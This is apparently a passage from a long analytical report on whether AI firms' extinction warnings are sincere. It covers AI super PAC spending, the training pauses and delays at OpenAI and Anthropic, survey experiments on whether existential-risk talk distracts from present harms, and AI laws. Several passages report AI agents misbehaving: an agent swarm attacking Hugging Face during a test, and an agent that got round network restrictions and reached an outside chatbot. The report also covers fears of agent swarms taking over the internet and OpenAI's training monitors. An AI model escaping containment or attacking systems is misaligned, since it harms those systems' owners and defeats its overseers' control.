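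After that the industry became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts total spending by AI super PACs at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups that want more safety rules and $27.9 million from groups that want fewer. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million. Leading the Future's candidates lost all three competitive general election races it entered. Public First's Democratic candidates won, and its Republicans mostly lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, so these results reflect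 the parties' fortunes more than AI money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern in the cryptocurrency industry, which spent much more, won easily in safe seats and lost most of the close general election races. Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

This spending counts against a simple version of the capture claim. If the leading companies were using fear to win rules that protect them, Altman's deputy, Brockman, wouldn't be paying to defeat an author of those rules. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but he would be unlikely to work against a strategy his company depended on. The claim remains plausible only for Anthropic, which paid to promote regulation and could benefit from some of it.

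### Who pays for the warnings, and who pays for the backlash

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute got most of its endowment from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum and has no obvious stake in a leading AI company.

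The election groups that favour regulation have more varied backers. Gage lists staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and teachers' unions. The unions belong to a camp that worries more about who controls AI than about machines taking over, so fear of extinction did not motivate all of the $44.4 million in spending.

Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 X posts from the campaign against the warnings and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Each kind of post became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many came from accounts tied to the White House or to groups opposed to regulation, including Leading the Future and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

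Johnston's analysis shows that people with a financial interest helped spread the backlash, but not that they organised it. He searched for accounts pushing this message, so he was bound to find busy ones, and a resignation that made headlines around the world would have set off a burst of criticism without any planning. Some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry. Johnston also has a side in the dispute, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to take safety more seriously. He says that the groups spreading the warnings are well funded too and deserve the same suspicion.

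The figures on campaign money come from interested parties as well. Transformer, whose tracker Gage relies on, belongs to a journalism centre that has received grants from funders of AI safety work, and White is a longstanding critic of the technology industry. Their totals come from federal filings that anyone can check, but much of the other funding is undisclosed. White notes in the newsletter Citation Needed that neither Public First Action nor Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future that campaigns against stricter rules, has to name its donors. Anthropic's $40 million is public because the company chose to announce it.

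## Have the companies acted on their own warnings?

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than what its chief executive writes. If a company issues warnings only to sell AI or win favourable rules, it should prefer actions that get noticed but require little sacrifice, such as signing statements or postponing work that was already late. Leaders who are truly afraid should be willing to lose money or fall behind a rival, and to let outsiders check that they have done so.

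Competition makes it hard to judge from a company's actions whether its leaders believe their own warnings. Leaders who fear AI but expect a rival to overtake them would probably slow down a little, keep building, and ask governments to slow everyone down. Leaders who don't believe their own warnings might do the same. To tell them apart, we have to look at how much the company lost by pausing, whether it had committed to the pause beforehand, and who could verify it.

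### The calls to slow down

Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026 and explained the decision in terms of what happens when one developer pauses for safety.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They saw a real risk that progress would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI progress, because every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A company that agreed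 to slow down would need to know that its rivals were slowing down too, and there is currently no way to check.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

Two months later the company heads went further. The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted a slowdown too. Sam Altman then told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

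In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) explained why he now favoured slowing down. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

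Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

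Support came within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that afternoon. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the three promised a particular delay in his post. But in an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

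Late that night David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they refused, he wrote, everyone would know that their call had been "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. It was reasonable to ask for action, but the companies' response can't reveal their motives as clearly as Sacks wanted. A company that refused might be cynical or might only fear being overtaken, and one that paused briefly might still be seeking favourable rules.

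Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos, objected to who was setting the terms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. As the leader, Anthropic had an obvious interest in everyone slowing down at once.

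### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI had already slowed down before Sacks's challenge. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's internal safety policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run "remains on hold".

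This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The policy had already committed the company to pausing at the Critical level, so the pause looks less like a spontaneous sacrifice. But it is also evidence that a company can keep a safety promise when doing so becomes inconvenient.

The pause did not keep Astra off the market for long, and OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Siddiqui reports that demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. In August, Altman had said that he still expected new models soon and thought the pause would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026) in the Yicai report *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

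OpenAI has also taken a less visible step by expanding the system that watches its models during training and tests. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Unlike a two-week pause, the monitoring is ongoing. It also helps OpenAI avoid another embarrassing break-in, so the company might have expanded it even without any fear of extinction.

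Some commenters suspected that the August pause was marketing, or that "safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. That pressure gave it more reason to look for an excuse, but also made a real delay more damaging.

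OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, after an agent got round network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its latest models, along with any other internal use of them that involved tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers carried on as usual. OpenAI also decided to abandon the training run in which the incident happened and start a new one with more alignment work. Abandoning the run is probably the clearest loss it accepted, though nobody outside the company knows how much the run had cost.

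### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's main response came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and he said it might be extended if safety work went too slowly. He said no incident had forced the decision. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work in the meantime and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

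Anthropic had delayed other releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its tools for detecting misuse weren't good enough. It had also restricted its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company, so Anthropic has at least begun to keep the one firm promise it made in September.

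The most novel measure is Anthropic's rule that, after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to improve later ones. The rule is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as experimental. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's.

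Suppose a company takes 120 days to get from one leading model to the next. If researchers did no useful work during the wait, a 14-day rule would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a 60- to 90-day rule by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

| | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release; the largest planned run, for longer | The launch of GPT-6 Astra, complete by 11 September |
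| **OpenAI, September** | Training, evaluation and tool use with its latest models | ChatGPT and the service for developers |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model, until at least January | Sales of existing Claude models |

Fundraising also continued. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days later. If it had wanted to use its restraint as advertising, it would have done better to announce the delay before the sale. However, it already had the investors' money when it made the announcement.

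On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Was it enough to matter?

The cost of Anthropic's delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic has not stopped selling anything, so it loses only what the new model would have earned by arriving earlier, and perhaps some customers who switch to a rival with a better one. The loss is therefore not a full six weeks of sales, which would come to at least $7.5 billion because the company was earning more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to 刘.

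The six-week delay is modest but not trivial in terms of technical progress. METR estimates that the length of task public models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 30% in six weeks, which is roughly how far Anthropic would fall behind a competitor that kept going. But Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

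The companies made sacrifices, but none nearly as large as their warnings would seem to justify. They also did more than in 2023, when no leading laboratory joined the proposed six-month pause. Sacks's prediction has not come true as stated, since both companies slowed some of their work without being legally required to. Unlike Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's second pause came just after an agent had escaped its test environment. That makes the pause weaker evidence than it might seem, because the company had ordinary reasons to stop and fix the problem.

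The remaining suspicion is that the companies want to shape regulation. Amodei is open about this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the voluntary measures as first steps towards the rules he wants Congress to pass. Whether that amounts to regulatory capture depends on the rules. The waiting period he proposes would bind Anthropic more tightly than its own voluntary one does. He would leave states free to go further than federal law in most areas. He also wrote that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", which contradicts Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants government approval to replace product liability.

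Berkowitz suggests a more plausible commercial motive: putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Members of Congress were pressing for action at the time, and Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Anthropic would be much better off with embedded evaluators and a waiting period than with a ban, so its measures could be sincere and also help it avoid something worse. This explanation fits the timing of the September essay well, but it fits less well with the decision to accept a delay in November, after the midterm elections and with no incident to answer for.

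### Why a frightened company might keep building

Anthropic builds a technology that it considers potentially one of the most dangerous in history. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders.

A simple example, with invented percentages, shows how the bet could make sense. A careful company, which wants only to make a catastrophe less likely, has one less careful rival.

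| Chance of catastrophe | The rival races | The rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **The careful company races** | 20% | 16% |
| **The careful company slows down** | 22% | 10% |

If the rival races, the careful company should race too, because slowing down alone would let the less careful developer build the first dangerous system and raise the risk from 20% to 22%. If the rival slows down, the careful company should also slow down, because that cuts the risk from 16% to 10%. Both companies could be sincerely afraid and still race, at twice the risk they would face if they agreed to slow down. A company in this position would keep building while asking for a rule that bound everyone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described much the same situation when he signed the July statement, writing that no individual actor was willing to stop alone.

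Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

Critics reply that a company can use this argument to excuse almost anything. The example depends on the 22%, which reflects the careful company's belief that it is safer than its rival. If slowing down alone would reduce the risk to 18%, perhaps because the rival would feel less pressure to hurry, the company should slow down whatever the rival does. Companies are poor judges of this, since nearly every developer can think of itself as the careful one. OpenAI's founders added a competitor to the race, partly justifying their company as a safer alternative to Google. Amodei later left OpenAI because he thought it did not take the dangers seriously enough, and added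 another competitor by helping to found Anthropic.

Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger very seriously, makes this objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei defends what he calls a "race to the top", in which a successful company's good practices spread to its competitors. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. But he concedes that being ahead also "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own safety standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei also admits that a company can set an example without leading, which weakens the case for trying to stay ahead.

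The competitive trap is real, but it excuses less than the companies sometimes suggest. It gives a company a reason to keep up with its rivals, not to extend its lead, so the company in front has the weakest excuse. If Karpf is right that this is Anthropic, it could probably wait longer than six weeks without falling behind. Competition also doesn't prevent a company from letting in inspectors or saying in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic has let in inspectors, but since February it has gone backwards on saying what would make it stop. Amodei now says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which leaves the decision to the company's own judgement. OpenAI's August pause is a better model in this respect, because a written threshold helped to trigger it.

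Anthropic must decide in January whether its safety work is good enough for training to begin. The evaluators now inside the company will be able to judge that decision, and if Anthropic lets them publish their views, outsiders will have more evidence than another essay would give them.

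## Does talk of extinction make people worry less about present harms?

Critics who say that talk of an AI takeover diverts attention from present harms may have in mind the attention of the public, journalists, legislators, or foundations that fund research. The public is the easiest group to test, because researchers can show warnings to only some people, then ask everyone what they worry about.

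### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran this test on 10,800 people in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and nobody took part twice.

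One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers to society, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated only AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked for all three ratings. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's answers.

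| Rating (scale) | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
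| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The figures in bold are still statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

The warnings slightly raised the average rating of existential risk, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Concern about immediate harm did not fall. Six of the seven estimates show an increase, though only one is clearly more than noise.

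The exception is the effect that critics predict. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, and the result only just missed significance (an adjusted P-value of 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June P-value is consistent with a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not with one of 0.4, so a small displacement effect is still possible on this one rating.

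Hoes and Gilardi conclude that warnings of extinction do not distract people from immediate harms, which participants in every group still saw as more likely than existential ones. Their title makes this claim more firmly than the text, which reports a lack of consistent evidence for distraction. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talk of distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

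### The limits of five headlines

Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, and a month of alarming front-page news might have a different effect. Longer exposure can change people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But an audience with a median estimate of 50% at the start is very different from the general public, and the survey's results on existential risk don't show whether people's other worries changed.

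Many participants, including those in the control group, had probably heard company heads warn of extinction by February 2024, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on top of what people already believed. All the data also predate the alarm of September 2026 by more than two years.

The results show what people say they believe, which may differ from what they do. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development and asked others about AI policy, but the main article reports only the ratings.

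The experiments also added warnings to what people would otherwise have read, whereas in a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about a faulty benefits system. Readers can't worry about a case they never hear of, and an experiment that doesn't change press coverage can't detect this effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, sensibly concludes that the study is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation.

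### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers faced a similar question earlier. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber developed in the 1990s, people worry less about the environment as their other worries grow. The hypothesis gained support after the 2008 recession, when economic trouble seemed to displace concern about the climate. If it also holds for AI, fear of extinction will make people worry less about wrongful arrests or lost jobs.

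The COVID-19 pandemic was a hard test of the idea that worry about one threat reduces worry about another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people considered climate change, three did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19. The researchers acknowledge that school strikes, floods and wildfires between the two surveys could have hidden some loss of concern due to the pandemic, but few people in the sample had taken part in the protests, whereas the pandemic had disrupted everyone's life.

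What people talked about changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by 56%, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that people in the United States shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing picked up during that autumn's wildfires and then fell again. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026) summarises earlier work that found much better evidence that threats compete for people's attention than that they compete for their worry.

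The Zurich experiments do not settle the question, because Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, while critics of takeover talk complain mainly about attention. During the pandemic, worry barely changed but attention did. A person could still think biased hiring software is a serious problem but stop reading, talking or writing to anyone about it.

The comparison with the pandemic probably exaggerates the danger, though, because talk of extinction competes for attention much less strongly than a virus that closes schools. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not even produced sustained public mobilisation against the risk of extinction, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate extinction to their own lives. They wrote before the alarm of 2026.

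Extinction and biased software are also both AI risks, whereas a virus and the climate are separate subjects. A rival hypothesis, which psychologists call affect generalisation, is that worry about one danger spills over into others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* compares the two hypotheses and describes the existing evidence as mixed. Spillover seems more likely when both dangers concern the same subject. Somebody who has just read that AI might kill everyone has a new reason to distrust the AI that sorts job applications, and the increases in the February experiment weakly fit that pattern.

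### What people feared in 2026

Polls can't isolate the effect of a warning, but they cover the period the experiments missed. On 30 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Of the same respondents, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

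More ordinary worries were at least as common. An earlier edition of the Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. About 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. King's College London found that 57% of the British public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race, while 76% were concerned about its effect on government surveillance and 84% about its effect on misinformation.

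Most Americans also want the industry to slow down. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% said AI companies should do so, and another 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety.

Differences between these polls do not show that opinion changed, because different pollsters asked different questions. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In October, the AP-NORC poll behind Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the figure at 64%, but this does not mean that the warnings of September had calmed people down. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people take a middle answer when the pollster offers one, which shrinks the other groups. For the same reason, the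 gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and an older, lower YouGov figure does not show a trend.

### Did one worry grow at the other's expense?

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by repeating a question in the same words, and they have done this for few questions about AI. YouGov has the best series on extinction. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked more than 20,000 Americans how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That November, 43% were. Concern has grown since 2023, but mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

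Worry about everyday harms grew over roughly the same years. The Pew figures in the table come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Repeated question | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64% (2024) | 71% (June) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) |
| Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete, workers only (Quinnipiac) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March) |
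| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March) |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

The last row is the most useful because its two 2026 figures come from before and after the September alarm. The difference between them is well within the margin of error. Quinnipiac's March release includes no figure for human survival, so it isn't certain how much fear of extinction rose in between, but after a month of headlines about extinction, worry about daily life was roughly the same as in the spring.

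That isn't what we would expect if people had a finite pool of worry, but it doesn't refute the diversion claim, because nobody knows what the figures would have been without the warnings. Suppose that, without them, worry about jobs would have risen from 64% to 76%. The warnings would then have reduced it by five points, and Pew would still have recorded a rise. We also can't conclude that either fear feeds the other, since both could have grown because AI became much more capable.

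National averages can also obscure opposite shifts among age groups. Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 39% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%. A weak entry-level job market would explain the rise among young adults at least as well as posts on X by Anthropic's staff.

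A better test would question the same people twice, as the British climate study did. If fear of extinction displaces other worries, concern about jobs or surveillance should increase least among the people whose fear grew most. A crude comparison of political groups suggests instead that the two kinds of worry go together. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that they feared technology would end humanity (46% against 37%), and to tell Quinnipiac in March that they were very concerned about AI in general (49% against 28%). Party loyalty could account for both differences.

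Respondents might expect all the everyday harms in the table to affect them or their children. No question covers false matches in facial recognition or fraud scores for people on benefits, which mostly hurt someone else. People have good reason to keep worrying about their own jobs whatever is in the news. Their concern for strangers depends much more on press coverage, so if talk of extinction displaces any concern, it is probably concern about harms to strangers.

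## Has talk of extinction pushed present harms out of law and funding?

People can worry about extinction and wrongful arrest at the same time, but legislatures have time to debate only a limited number of bills. House committees in Washington approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). When floor time is that scarce, a bill on AI takeover could easily displace one on hiring software. Foundation budgets and front-page space are also limited, so if talk of extinction diverts anything from present harms, the effect should show in law, funding and news coverage.

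### The summit and the executive order of 2023

Extinction first reached the top of the political agenda in autumn 2023. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments, companies and researchers to a summit on the safety of the most advanced AI, held at Bletchley Park that November. Three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with topics related to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality.

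More than 100 unions and civil society groups wrote to Sunak to protest that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most, such as people fired by an algorithm. The organisers had already said that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to bias and job losses. They had a point, since a country can ban biased hiring software on its own but can't stop other countries from building a dangerous model. But that reasoning doesn't answer the groups' complaint about who was included in the summit.

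American policy at the time doesn't fit the diversion claim. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to share their safety tests with the government. It also told federal agencies to act on discrimination, fraud, privacy and the treatment of workers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that month that playing up hypothetical dangers shifts money and legislative attention away from existing harms, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". As the summit opened, Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke in London about people AI was already hurting, and ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on such harms.

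President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, ending both its safety tests and its work on discrimination. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026.

The Paris summit of February 2025 suggests that fear of extinction was not the main obstacle to international rules on present harms. Its French hosts gave less attention to extinction and more to jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest, yet nobody agreed to binding rules. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A new foundation for public-interest AI did start with $400 million.

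Critics can point to a British decision a few days later. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. But Britain's wish to get on with the Trump administration probably influenced the decision, and other British regulators still handle discrimination.

### Europe postponed its rules on present harms

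The European Union's AI Act fits the diversion claim better than anything in American law. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and built it around risky uses of AI. The eight main categories of high-risk use include hiring, public benefits, policing and border control, so they cover software like the Dutch fraud model. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, explains that legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. Makers of the most powerful models must assess "systemic" risks, and the chapter's code of practice lists loss of control among them.

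In June 2026 the EU amended the act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that most high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The EU's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models was not delayed and still began in August 2026. Officials can therefore already act against a company that ignores the risk of losing control of its model, while a job applicant must wait until December 2027 for protection from biased software.

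The diversion claim predicts this pattern, but the politicians gave other reasons. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the act overregulates and dismisses most of the changes as cosmetic, reports that they spoke of "simplification" and of protecting Europe's competitiveness. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were also late. The chapter on general-purpose models binds a few dozen developers at most, whereas the high-risk rules reach every bank, employer and police force that uses AI to make important decisions. This larger group would have wanted a delay even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

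Europe postponed the expensive rules on present harms but strengthened some of the cheap ones. The Omnibus tightened the limits on intimate deepfakes and AI-made images of child abuse, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on time, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains.

### Three states with both kinds of law

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced AI models. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

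These laws do very little about present harms. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Adam Raine's death would fall far below that threshold, as would almost any wrongful arrest. But the same states have passed other laws on AI.

| State | Law on catastrophic risk | Examples of laws on present harms |
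|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 (2025) | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts (2025) |
| New York | RAISE Act (2025) | A similar rule for companion chatbots (2025); New York City requires bias audits of hiring software (2021) |
| Illinois | SB 315 (2026) | Employers may not use AI that discriminates (2024); AI may not provide therapy (2025) |

Several of the protections in the table passed after 2023, when extinction was already a political subject, so attention to extinction doesn't always prevent laws on present harms. The table can't show that laws on catastrophe helped these protections pass. Legislators who favor regulating AI will tend to pass both kinds of law, and they might have passed more on hiring or surveillance if they had spent less time on frontier models.

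California's record also shows how misleading a single year can be. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and Swoboda and colleagues counted these decisions as evidence against the diversion claim. In 2025 he signed SB 53 and vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. By the same reasoning, those decisions would be evidence for the claim. A simpler reading is that Newsom weighs each bill's cost to business, and that the order in which the bills reach him is largely chance.

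In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. Businesses complained about the cost, and in 2025 the state postponed the law before it took effect. Colorado had no law on catastrophic risk at the time, so legislatures can delay protections against present harms even when extinction is not a competing concern.

### What Congress has considered

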